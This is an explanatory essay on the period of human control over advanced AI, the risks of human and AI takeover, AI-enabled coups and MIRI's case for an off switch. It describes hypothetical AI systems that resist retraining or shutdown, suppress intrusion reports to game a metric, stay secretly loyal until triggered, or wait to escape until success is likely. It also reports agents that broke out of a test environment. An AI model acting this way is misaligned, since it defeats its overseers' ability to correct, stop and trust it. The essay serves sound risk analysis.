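# The Period of Human Control as a Time of Danger in the Development of Advanced AI

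## What the period of human control is

The period of human control is the time in which artificial intelligence (AI) is capable enough to cause or prevent a catastrophe while people can still direct, correct or stop it. The term is used in a debate about when advanced AI is most dangerous. Some writers think most of the danger falls within this period, because people may order powerful, obedient systems to do terrible things. Others think it comes at the end of the period, when people can no longer control the systems. The debate often includes a further claim that advanced systems will one day judge their makers by how humans used resources and treated other minds.

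Much of this writing is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. No such system exists, but the period of human control does not depend on one, because a far less capable system could still disable a power grid.

### Two conditions and no fixed dates

The first condition is that an AI system is capable of causing or preventing a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but humanity could recover, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. A chess program doesn't meet the condition, however well it plays. A system that finds unknown flaws in the software of hospitals and power stations might meet it. The condition includes preventing a catastrophe because engineers can use the same skill to repair those flaws.

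The second condition, control, includes three powers, and an operator can have some without the others. Directing a system means setting its goal. Correcting it means noticing that it is doing the wrong thing and changing what it does. Stopping it requires only a working switch, which an operator may well still have long after she can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, places the loss of control at the point where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A report from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, sets a stricter standard, under which whoever controls a thing must be able to test and evaluate it accurately and then adjust it. An operator who can stop a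 system but cannot judge its outputs has already lost control by that standard.

The period of human control lasts as long as people can overrule AI systems on decisions that matter. It ends at the handover, the point after which they no longer can, whether or not anyone chose to give up control.

The period is hard to date, partly because AI capabilities advance unevenly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cyber operations and mathematics long before it does so generally. The period may therefore begin in network security while it is still far off in other fields. It may also begin without the public knowing, since companies use their newest systems internally first.

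The end of the period is even harder to date. In the older accounts, AI systems seize control quickly, and a historian could date the end to a particular week. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which gave a rival account its name, describes a change with no such clear date. Machines become more competitive than people in almost every social role, and human influence declines even if each system does what its designers intended. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual view, cites one version in which autonomy declines slowly until it reaches a tipping point. People living through such a decline might not notice it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in military systems the losses may be too subtle to detect before humans have ceded authority.

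People can also regain control after losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a quantity between 0, no meaningful agency, and 1, strong effective influence. A low value describes only the moment of assessment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. If a state loses its networks to an AI system for a week and then recovers them, the handover has not happened, although nobody could have been sure of that during the week.

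### Four stages in one example

Take a government that uses AI to defend its hospitals, tax records and power grid against cyberattack.

At first the AI is a tool. An analyst gives it a file of network traffic, it marks the connections that look suspicious, and she decides what to do about them. Between requests it does nothing. All three powers are intact. But the period of human control may already have begun, because attackers can use a tool that finds unknown flaws in common software as a weapon.

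The next stage is a supervised agent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. The ministry tells this agent to keep intruders out of the hospital network. It patches servers, isolates infected machines and records what it has done. Staff read a sample of the records, approve drastic steps such as cutting a region off the internet, and can interrupt the agent at any time. Under British guidance to regulators, people must be able to interrupt a system however safe or autonomous it is, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026. The analyst no longer sees each action before it happens, so a mistake can continue for some time before anyone catches it.

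At the third stage nobody can check the system's advice. Suppose the attackers now use AI too, and attacks unfold faster than a person can read an alert. (OpenAI expects models soon to drive most security work, including defence against other models.) One evening the system recommends replacing the control software in every electrical substation before morning. The minister asks why and receives an analysis that her best engineers would need a month to verify. She has the authority to refuse, but the last forty recommendations turned out well and refusing could lead to a blackout, so she approves the replacement.

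She can still switch the system off, but that would leave the country undefended while its rivals keep their own systems running. She can no longer correct the system's faults. Chan and colleagues describe how this happens in AI research: as people take less part in the work, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find faults. A ministry would lose them too once the engineers who used to do the job had retired. It could use a second AI to check the first, but Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

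At the fourth stage, nobody can overrule the system. If the minister orders a shutdown, the system might block the order because it treats it as an attack on the network it protects. Or the switch might still work, but no government will ever use it because the grid can no longer run for an hour without the system. The AI disobeys only in the first case, but both result from handing control of the grid to the system.

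The stages can overlap, and a government can return to an earlier one. One ministry may use a tool to run its payroll and a system it cannot check for missile warning, and a government that keeps training human engineers may move back from the third stage to the second. The definitions also give different answers for the third stage. If a working switch is enough, the period continues, but under the stricter standard from Tsinghua CISS it is over, or nearly over.

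### Legal control and practical control

The law may stay exactly the same throughout this. The minister still has the authority to decide and signs the orders. This is nominal control, a right to decide that comes from statutes, contracts or company rules. Practical control is the ability to change the outcome by deciding differently. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi considers people with only nominal control to have lost control already.

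People constantly delegate decisions without losing control over them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they routinely keep ways to change the objectives, rules and authority they have handed out. A minister who lets an agent block traffic without asking her has given up very little control if she could change its instructions tomorrow and the change would take effect. But many such decisions, each reasonable, can together weaken the institutions through which people would challenge or reverse any one of them.

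The House of Lords Library, drawing on the International AI Safety Report of 2025, distinguishes two ways people can lose practical control of AI. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising proper oversight. They may find the system's decisions too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or they may trust automated decisions too much, which is called automation bias. Competition can also push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines oversight, either because someone designed it to resist control or because it has acquired goals of its own. The minister who signs what she cannot check is an example of passive loss, because the system has not resisted her and she still formally gives the order.

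Competition makes the passive route hard to leave. thezvi argues that if anyone who holds back falls behind, people will hand over control voluntarily and quickly. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds a political loop in which companies that profit from replacing people gain economic power, then use it to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement, which gives them more power. Both arguments describe plausible mechanisms, but nobody has observed the whole process run to its end. The House of Lords Library reported that experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

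### Where things stand in late 2026

The leading systems are mostly in the supervised stage. Chan and colleagues report that agents complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and that AI systems did 26% of research and development work at the developer Anthropic in August with only high-level human supervision. Supervision has also failed. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment in July (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), and paused again in September after agents had gone beyond their instructions (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) and disclosed a further episode on 18 November (Hindustan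 Times). The pauses show that people could still stop the work, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September, cautions that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control over more capable ones.

### What could go wrong, and to whom

Misuse is harm that an AI system does because a person directs it to. If the minister orders the cyber-defence system to break into the opposition's email before an election, and it does, the system has worked as designed. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals nobody intended it to have. If the developers trained the system to keep reported intrusions low, it might learn to suppress the reports, which would make the figures look excellent without making the hospitals any safer.

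Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment in this sense fixes the second fault but not the first, since a perfectly aligned system would break into the email even more reliably. Grey and Segerie add systemic risk, in which harm comes from many systems and institutions acting together, even if none of them behaves badly. The slow decline described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is an example.

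The extreme form of misuse is a human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power. For example, the general in charge of the cyber-defence system could use it to silence parliament's communications and freeze his opponents' bank accounts. Earlier plotters needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and clerks, but Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce how much human cooperation a seizure of power requires. The extreme form of misalignment is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize lasting power against human wishes. Parliament's communications could be silenced in the same way without any general giving the order, and for the first few days the public might be unable to tell which kind of takeover had happened.

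Either could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that its beneficiaries can keep in place indefinitely. Dictators have always had to fear their own guards and old age. A dictator whose AI system detects every conspiracy as soon as it forms, and enforces his orders after his death, has much less to fear. Lock-in can also happen without a dictator. Grey and Segerie worry about value lock-in, in which AI freezes present moral and political views before people have had time to improve on them. If moral views had been locked in when slavery was still widely accepted, it would not have been abolished.

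The handover, too, can happen peacefully. A parliament might vote to give the cyber-defence system final authority because the hospitals cannot wait the seconds that human approval takes, and it might not provide any way to take that authority back. The vote could be popular, and it could even be right if the system is good enough. Part of the dispute over the period of human control is whether anyone could know beforehand that the system is good enough.

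A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for their own sake. On most views, a dog is a moral patient and a firewall is not. Critics call it speciesism to give the dog's interests less weight merely because of its species. Grey and Segerie raise the possibility that future artificial minds could suffer, for instance if people created them in vast numbers to perform computational labour under terrible conditions. If the cyber-defence system were such a mind, the engineers would owe it moral consideration when deciding whether to wipe its memory every night.

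### Three questions that divide writers

How someone views the period of human control depends on whether they think catastrophe is more likely to come from the people who control AI or from AI that nobody controls. Someone who fears the people in control will see each additional year as more danger, at least while only a few people hold that control, whereas someone who fears uncontrolled AI will see it as protection and time to work on alignment. A person can hold both fears, and Chan and colleagues derive both from the same event, a sudden acceleration of AI research. Systemic harm doesn't fit this distinction well, because it may have no single culprit.

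Writers also disagree about what a system would do once it was free of control. It might look after people, ignore them, or remove them because they were in the way. The answer depends largely on whether greater intelligence brings better values. According to the orthogonality thesis, it does not, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Nobody can settle the matter by observation yet, because every system that researchers have studied was built and trained by humans, and none has held lasting power over them.

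The last question is whether past human conduct would affect what such a system did. The system could easily know about that conduct, since much of the record is in the text from which AI systems learn. But the record would also have to bear on something the system cared about and change how it treated people now alive, many of whom had little say in what was done. A system with no concern for animals would have no moral reason to hold factory farming against anyone, though it might still see the farms as evidence of how humans treat those weaker than themselves. Belief in a coming judgement therefore depends on a particular view of what free systems would value. A writer can fear the general without holding that view, and even while thinking the judgement a fantasy.

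## The view that the people in control are the danger

Writers who fear the people in control of AI more than AI itself disagree about the remedy. Some would welcome the handover because it would take the systems away from generals, executives and politicians. Others fear that these people could use obedient systems to make their power permanent before any handover, and want rules and institutions to stop them.

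### Gawdat's first dilemma

Mo Gawdat welcomes the handover. He was chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects, and wrote *Scary Smart* (2021), a book about AI. In the Digital Disruption podcast interview *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he argues that intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself and that AI magnifies whatever people already do with their power. He says most of the investment goes into four uses he calls killing, spying, gambling and selling. He believes the same technology could cure every disease and end poverty.

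Gawdat blames an arms race, which he calls the "first dilemma". Anyone with wealth or power knows that they will lose their position if a competitor leads in AI. America therefore races China, Google races OpenAI, and none of them dares to stop. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated.

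The table below turns the incentives Gawdat describes into ranks for two rivals, A and B, where 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 the worst. Each cell gives A's rank first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too, but 4 by racing, since A alone will then have the technology. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

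This explanation doesn't require anyone to be wicked, since even a president who cared only about protecting her citizens would race. It fits badly with Gawdat's other explanation, that there is a lot wrong with the morality of humanity. If the payoffs drive the race, kinder leaders would change little, but a treaty that changed the payoffs could end it with the present leaders still in office.

The result also depends on the order of the ranks, which Gawdat gives reasons to doubt. He sees two ways rivals might reach an agreement. One is mutually assured destruction, as with nuclear weapons. If a race by both sides is worse than letting the rival win, A no longer wants to race when B does. He calls the other mutually assured prosperity. His example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which countries fund jointly because none could do the work alone. If sharing AI would make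 each side better off than winning, joint restraint moves up to rank 4, and A will hold back as long as it trusts B to do the same.

Gawdat thinks AI offers shared prosperity on that scale. If he is right, the rivals are not in a prisoner's dilemma, though they may believe they are. His favourite example, the atomic bomb, supports this reading. He says American scientists built it because they feared a German bomb, when Germany had already given up its attempt. His source for this history is a chatbot he is writing a book with, which is a poor authority. Still, governments act on what they believe about their rivals, and a race can easily continue after the reason for starting it has gone.

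### The second dilemma

Gawdat's first dilemma concerned the development of AI, and his "second dilemma" concerns its use. He argues that a state with an excellent military AI system could not keep requiring a human to approve every launch for long. When one law firm starts using AI, he says, other firms must use it too or become irrelevant. The same reasoning applies to generals, because once one side lets AI control its missiles, the other cannot respond in time without AI of its own. A country that refuses to delegate must then depend on one that has for protection, and people have handed over control entirely.

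At this point, every ministry reaches the third stage of the cyber-defence example described earlier at the same time. Gawdat calls this "the moment of our salvation", though most people consider it the moment of greatest danger. He imagines a general who orders his AI army to kill a million people. The AI asks why he is being so stupid, when it could talk to the other side's AI and settle the matter in a microsecond.

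The argument from speed is strongest for decisions that must be made in seconds. A government may have to let a machine intercept incoming missiles, but it does not follow that a machine must decide whether to go to war or what terms to accept afterwards. Gawdat could reply that a fast enough war would be over before anyone had discussed its aims. Haste also makes human decisions worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He thought the American government would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours. Gawdat would treat this as a reason to delegate, but it is at least as good a reason for both sides to agree on slower weapons.

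### Twelve to fifteen years of dystopia

Gawdat has given more than one timetable. According to Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, he expects a dystopia to begin in 2027 and last 12 to 15 years, with disruption to freedom, human connection, accountability, people's sense of reality and the distribution of power. He blames this on what he calls "our stupidities as humans" rather than on AI taking control.

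In his Digital Disruption interview, he says the dystopia has already begun, and cites AI-assisted killing in the wars of 2024. He expects the second dilemma in 12 to 15 years, followed by total abundance. Later he predicts complete handover in 5 to 7 years, or 12 at most. He defines the second dilemma as the point at which people hand over control entirely, so these are two forecasts of the same event, and they overlap only at 12 years. He might mean that handover will start in a few fields well before it is complete, but he does not say so. He also says that anyone who claims to know the future is arrogant, and that when he calls something inevitable he is expressing a conviction.

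Whether the dystopia lasts 5 years or 15 matters to his own argument. Each extra year gives somebody more time to use obedient systems to seize power permanently, in which case the rescue might never come.

Gawdat thinks people can make the dystopia shorter and milder, and he wants governments to regulate the use of AI but not its design. On the podcast that Gizmodo reports on, he said that nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but cannot kill, though a state can make it a crime to kill someone with a hammer. The comparison works for a fraudster, who has to fear the courts, but not for a general who uses AI to take over the state, because he will then control the courts.

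### Other arguments for handing over

Van Belle reports that Ben Goertzel and Gabriel Axel Montes make a related claim in *The Consciousness Explosion* (2024), that the AI systems of the transition may be more dangerous than their successors. Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence." Fear of the transitional systems is understandable, since one could be strong enough to run a war and still obedient enough to run it for anybody. But the claim compares them with successors that nobody can yet observe, so the belief that the successors would be safer rests entirely on theories about what a superior mind would want.

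Handing control to AI can also appeal to people who don't particularly fear those now in power. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI systems will make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects, so people should eventually let AI make those decisions. The essay favours systems that revise their values in response to careful philosophical argument. It argues that if AI instead locked in something close to present human values, the world would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. Someone who opposes any handover might still think that, if one is coming, systems that can revise their values would be better recipients than systems that cannot.

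Gawdat wants to escape from bad masters, while the aim in the Forethought essay is to find better judges. A handover to systems that a dictator had trained to be loyal to him would achieve neither.

### Why human takeover could come first

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a dictator may arrive early. They are writing about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI takes over research and compresses perhaps a century of technological progress into a decade. They argue that some problems, such as an attempt by people to seize power, will arrive before there is a superintelligence able to solve them. This is a reply to the many people who expect an intelligence explosion and believe that only alignment matters. On that view, if alignment fails, AI takes over and nothing else counts, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve the remaining problems, so nobody needs to work on them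 now.

They compare how much help different plotters would need from AI to seize a country. AI has to supply whatever power a plotter lacks, whether that power comes from soldiers, money, legal authority or supporters. A president or the head of a large AI company starts with considerable power, whereas a misaligned system with no troops or bank account starts with almost none. The president therefore needs less help from AI, and because AI improves over time, systems that could give her enough help will exist sooner than systems that could take over unaided.

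A later, more capable system could not easily reverse a seizure of power. Those responsible would own it, and they would be unlikely to use it to restore the previous balance of power.

The danger from people might arrive only months before the danger from AI itself. An AI system that could do the work of a great power's armed forces could probably also do most AI research, so it could help build far more capable systems very quickly. People who had used such a system to seize a country would then face the danger of an AI takeover themselves unless they stopped all further development, and they might be too confident after their victory to stop. They would also have fewer ways to protect themselves. A legitimate government can have thousands of officials check what its systems are doing, but plotters have to trust the AI because officials might expose the plot. The AI could then take control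 from them without their noticing.

The argument also assumes that AI starts with almost nothing, which is not the case in Gawdat's second dilemma. A ministry that gives its AI system control of the missiles also gives it a large P, and if the system is misaligned, it starts from the same position as a disloyal general. The order of the two dangers therefore depends on whether governments delegate to AI before anyone attempts a coup.

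Even if human takeover becomes possible before AI takeover, it is not necessarily more likely. The amount T depends on the defenders, who may include judges, journalists, loyal officers and rival companies with AI of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse call AI takeover a major challenge that deserves more attention than it gets, and they do not claim that it is improbable. They discuss it only briefly because others have written about it at length. Their argument supports early work on preventing human takeover, since people cannot count on superintelligence to help with it afterwards.

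### How a small group could seize power

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups. They describe three developments that would make a coup easier, each by removing an obstacle that has stopped plotters in the past.

A plotter would no longer need other people's cooperation if AI systems did their jobs. For example, a general in charge of the cyber-defence system might want to freeze his opponents' bank accounts. Today his order would pass through a staff officer, a lawyer, someone at the finance ministry and several bank employees, any of whom could refuse it, delay it or call a newspaper. Each time an institution automates one of these jobs, it removes one of these people. Once they are all gone, the general needs only systems that carry out his orders.

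Those systems would also have to be loyal to him. He could arrange this openly if the law lets military AI answer to its commander and has no rule about unlawful commands. He could also do it secretly. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with the report's first author, covers loyalties that someone inserts while a system is being developed. Such a system might behave perfectly in every test and in everyday use, then serve the person it is secretly loyal to when he gives a signal. If it also helped to build the next generation of systems, it might pass the loyalty on. A human conspiracy of that size would probably leak because thousands of people would know about it, but a secret loyalty might be known only to the two or three people who tampered with the training.

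Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to the best systems before their release. If progress is fast, a lead of a few months could give a handful of executives the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and propagandists, while neither the government nor their competitors had anything comparable.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model of two economies to show how a short lead can grow. An economy at time t has size e^(t^n), where e is about 2.72, and country A is ahead of country B by a period c on the same curve. The ratio of their sizes is then e^((t+c)^n − t^n). With n = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, the ratio stays constant at e^c. With n = 2, the growth rate itself increases. If c = 1, the ratio becomes e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. Country B falls further and further behind even though it does everything A did, one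 period later. Real growth may not accelerate in this way for long, but the model shows why a lead might be decisive this decade even if it would be harmless in a normal one.

These developments could lead to a coup in several ways. In his conversation with Wiblin, Davidson distinguishes between the military seizing power, a private group building its own armed force, and an elected leader slowly destroying a democracy from within.

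In a military coup, the plotters take over an AI-controlled force that already exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the plotters could do this through hidden access points in the software, instructions added by an insider, or a cyberattack. They note that a successful cyberattack lets the attacker use an army's tanks, which a bomb would only destroy.

A private group might instead build its own force. This seems unrealistic for a company today, since it would need factories, raw materials and a lot of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could become feasible if robots learn to build factories and more robots, because a company at the technical frontier could then expand its production extremely fast.

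An elected leader could use AI to seize power gradually. She might monitor her opponents, replace reluctant civil servants with compliant software and draft regulations faster than courts could review them. She could point to real savings at every step. By the time the public understood what had happened, the people who could have resisted her would have lost their jobs.

Any of these routes could end in lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a regime to a religion, which can survive for centuries partly because believers copy its scriptures unchanged. A ruler could copy loyal AI officials unchanged too.

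These are inferences about systems that do not yet exist. No government has automated enough of its army for a coup of this kind, and ordinary soldiers would still be armed while it did so. The plotter must also solve the alignment problem, at least for his own purposes, or the systems will serve somebody or something else during the coup.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against these mechanisms. Developers and governments should adopt rules that require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, no matter who asks. Human subordinates can refuse such orders, and these rules would restore that check when AI replaces them. Independent testers should check AI systems for hidden loyalties. Information security should limit even senior executives' access, since they are among the people most able to misuse the systems. Governments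 should buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised company cannot put the whole army under a coup plotter's control, and more than one branch of government should oversee its use.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest distributing data centres and the essential parts of the semiconductor industry across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI systems available to many parties. But wider access also reaches more people who would misuse these systems.

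They also argue that some of these measures will only be possible for a short time. While nobody knows who will lead in AI, two countries that each have a fair chance of winning the race, and want to avoid losing everything, could agree that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having all of them, because each additional share adds less value than the one before. If, for example, the value of a share were its square root, a certain fifth would be worth about 0.45, while the gamble would be worth only 0.2. Once the winner is known, it has no reason to share anything, so the agreement has to be binding before then. Similarly, almost every politician within a country might vote today for a law that prevents any small group from seizing the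 government, but those who later discover that they belong to such a group will change their minds.

It is hard to hold a future winner to a promise because the winner will be stronger than whoever tries to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might help, for instance if two countries built a treaty into their automated armies in a way that each could verify. Neither government would then be able to decide to break the treaty.

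### How often people make this argument

Few studies have counted how often people blame human misuse versus AI itself. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did so in *Why They Disagree* for guests of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series in which scientists and technology executives often discuss AI. They used nearly all of its first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

Two language models separately read a summary of what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI and broke the summary down into reasoning chains, each with a conclusion and the premises that support it, including premises the guest left unspoken. A third model compared the results and settled the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. They then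 grouped the chains on each side by their causal story.

One of these groups, labelled "Risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI agency", contains 8 chains from 8 speakers. The speakers argue that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, that the harm these systems do comes from human decisions they enable or amplify, and that the danger to civilisation therefore starts with people. Only one of the 38 optimistic groups is larger, with 10 chains for the view that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. The largest pessimistic group, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, has 14 chains from 12 speakers.

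The misuse argument appears among the optimists because the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" refer to existential risk from AI, and a guest who says that the trouble comes from people is reassuring about that risk. Sergey Levine, for example, said that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse. He counts as an optimist about existential risk and a pessimist about the safety and reliability of AI systems.

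Some pessimists also fear the people who control AI more than AI itself. Seven speakers, in one pessimistic chain each, warn that a few companies or states could use AI to establish authoritarian control, possibly forever. Three more pessimistic chains concern malicious individuals who want to do as much damage as they can. MacAskill and Moorhouse's position belongs here, but Gawdat's is hard to place because he is pessimistic only about the next decade. The figure of 8 therefore leaves out much of the support for this view.

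Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but the figure of 8 also depends on the later step in which the models sorted chains into groups. The podcast's guests are also not a random sample of experts, so the study shows that the argument is familiar among prominent people but cannot show what share of researchers hold it.

Koçak and colleagues also compared opposing chains to find where the speakers disagreed. In the debate on existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. The dispute between Gawdat and those who want to check the powerful is similar. Both sides think tyranny is terrible, but they disagree about what will happen to an obedient system as it becomes more intelligent.

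### Why would the products of an arms race be benign?

Gawdat distrusts the people building advanced AI but trusts what they will eventually build. He often compares AI to the infant Superman, who became a hero because good parents raised him. Geoff Nielson, his interviewer at Digital Disruption, raised a difficulty when he asked whether AI's current parents wanted a hero or wanted to enslave a powerful being for their own ends. Gawdat conceded that those in power are directing AI towards killing, spying, gambling and selling.

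He nevertheless gives several reasons for confidence. He thinks that a system's character comes more from its training data than from its code. He calls its engineers its biological parents and the people whose words it learns from its adoptive parents, and he thinks most of those people are decent. He also expects AI to go through a kind of adolescence, in which systems that learn more and more from other systems' output come to find their makers stupid and go their own way. He is sure that this way will be good because he believes that superior intelligence avoids waste and that war is wasteful.

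The story of the adopted parents leaves out how developers change a system after training it on text from the internet. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that human evaluators look for signs of misaligned behaviour, which developers then penalise. A defence contractor could use the same technique to penalise any hesitation about attacking a target, whether lawful or unlawful. A system trained on the writing of billions of decent people would learn that most of them condemn massacres, but that would not guarantee that it shared their objection.

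Gawdat's reasons also undermine each other. If a system gets its good values from its training data, it may lose them as it grows away from that data. But if all superior intelligence becomes good however people raise it, there is little point in urging people to set a better example online.

The arms race makes matters worse for him. A ministry choosing between two systems, one of which sometimes argues with generals, will buy the other. It will also retrain or replace a system that starts to argue in service, and the first dilemma gives it strong reason to do so quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an open market will favour honest and reliable models, because users prefer them. That may be true of a model that helps people with their tax returns, but the people whom a surveillance system watches or a drone pursues are not its customers, so their preferences don't affect which system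 is bought.

A military system that refused its general's order to kill a million people would therefore be a misaligned system, on which this training had failed. The rescue Gawdat describes depends on developers failing to align their systems and on that failure happening to produce a kind one. The failure could just as well produce a system that ignored the order because it had plans of its own. The same problem applies to his picture of two AI systems settling a war in a microsecond, since they might agree to divide the world between them rather than to spare everyone.

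Gawdat's rescue also requires two AI systems. If one group has already used loyal AI to defeat its rivals, there is no opposing AI left to negotiate with. The obedience that makes his dystopia so terrible would have to disappear before anyone had used it to win outright, and he gives no reason to expect that it would.

The people who want to check human power have a related but smaller problem. They also want a system that will disobey the general, but they want people to decide in advance which orders it should refuse, test that it refuses them, and keep the ability to change the list. That is far safer than hoping the system happens to be benevolent. But in a real crisis, two people may each claim to be the lawful president and accuse the other of staging a coup. The system can't obey both, so its judgement about which of them is lying may decide who governs the country while the dispute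 lasts.

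## The views that danger begins when control ends, or that control will last

A general who uses AI to seize a country has to keep the AI obedient afterwards. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades, think he would fail if the AI were a superintelligence. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, by Rob Bensinger and Mitchell Howe, argues that it makes no difference whether a company, a democracy or a dictatorship builds such a system with present methods, because it would kill its builders along with everyone else. If this is right, the period of human control is the last time people can repair their mistakes, and the worst danger begins when it ends.

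### MIRI's argument

MIRI's argument starts from the expectation that AI will pass quickly from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In the board game Go, AI had never won a match against even the weakest professionals, and within a year it never lost one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can also give a system more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas evolution could not enlarge the human brain much further without widening the birth canal.

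A superintelligence would also pursue goals, by which MIRI means that it would keep pushing the world towards a particular long-term outcome. It could do this without any feelings, just as the chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever a move blocks it and keeps playing to win. Any long task in an unpredictable world requires the same persistence, and AI companies are trying to build it into their systems because it is worth money.

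People can also be obstacles to an AI system's goal. Suppose the ministry's cyber-defence system has learned to keep the number of reported intrusions low, and the engineers want to retrain it to report honestly. Retraining would work against its current goal, because the retrained system would report more intrusions. So would switching it off, if the number would then rise. A goal and the ability to plan are enough for the system to resist, even without a survival instinct. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so it would have reason to acquire those as well.

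This would matter much less if developers could choose the goal, but MIRI thinks they cannot. Researchers call the problem of picking the right goal outer alignment, and the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system inner alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the vast quantity of numbers that make up a modern AI system, adjusting them until the outputs score well. Engineers cannot tell from those numbers what goal the system has. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. A taste for sugar was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A goal that matches the developers' wishes during training could likewise stop matching them once the system has new options.

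MIRI does not expect tests to reveal the problem in time. Giving someone power in a board game while he knows you are watching doesn't show whether he would abuse real power. Suppose a system could achieve 100 units of what it values if it escaped control, 10 if it kept working under human correction, and 0 if it tried to escape and failed. If its chance of success is p, trying to escape has an expected value of 100p, which is better than continuing under correction only when p is above 10%. Below that, the system behaves exactly like a loyal one. Developers can safely run tests only while p is low. MIRI describes this as having to solve the problem on the "first critical try".

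After that, people would face something like a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans, completing almost two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI expects such a system to wipe people out, either because they are rivals or as a side effect of using the planet for something else. Whether the system would gain enough to make this worthwhile is a separate dispute. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

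MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Officials would track the relevant hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI then wants a halt to progress towards superintelligence, which could easily last for several generations of researchers. A long period of human control would help only by giving those researchers time to find a solution.

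### The disputed steps

Some people who build AI accept that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan" for it. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, far from MIRI's figure. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, but people who agree that the problem is unsolved disagree about what will follow.

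The steps about goals and testing are the most disputed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

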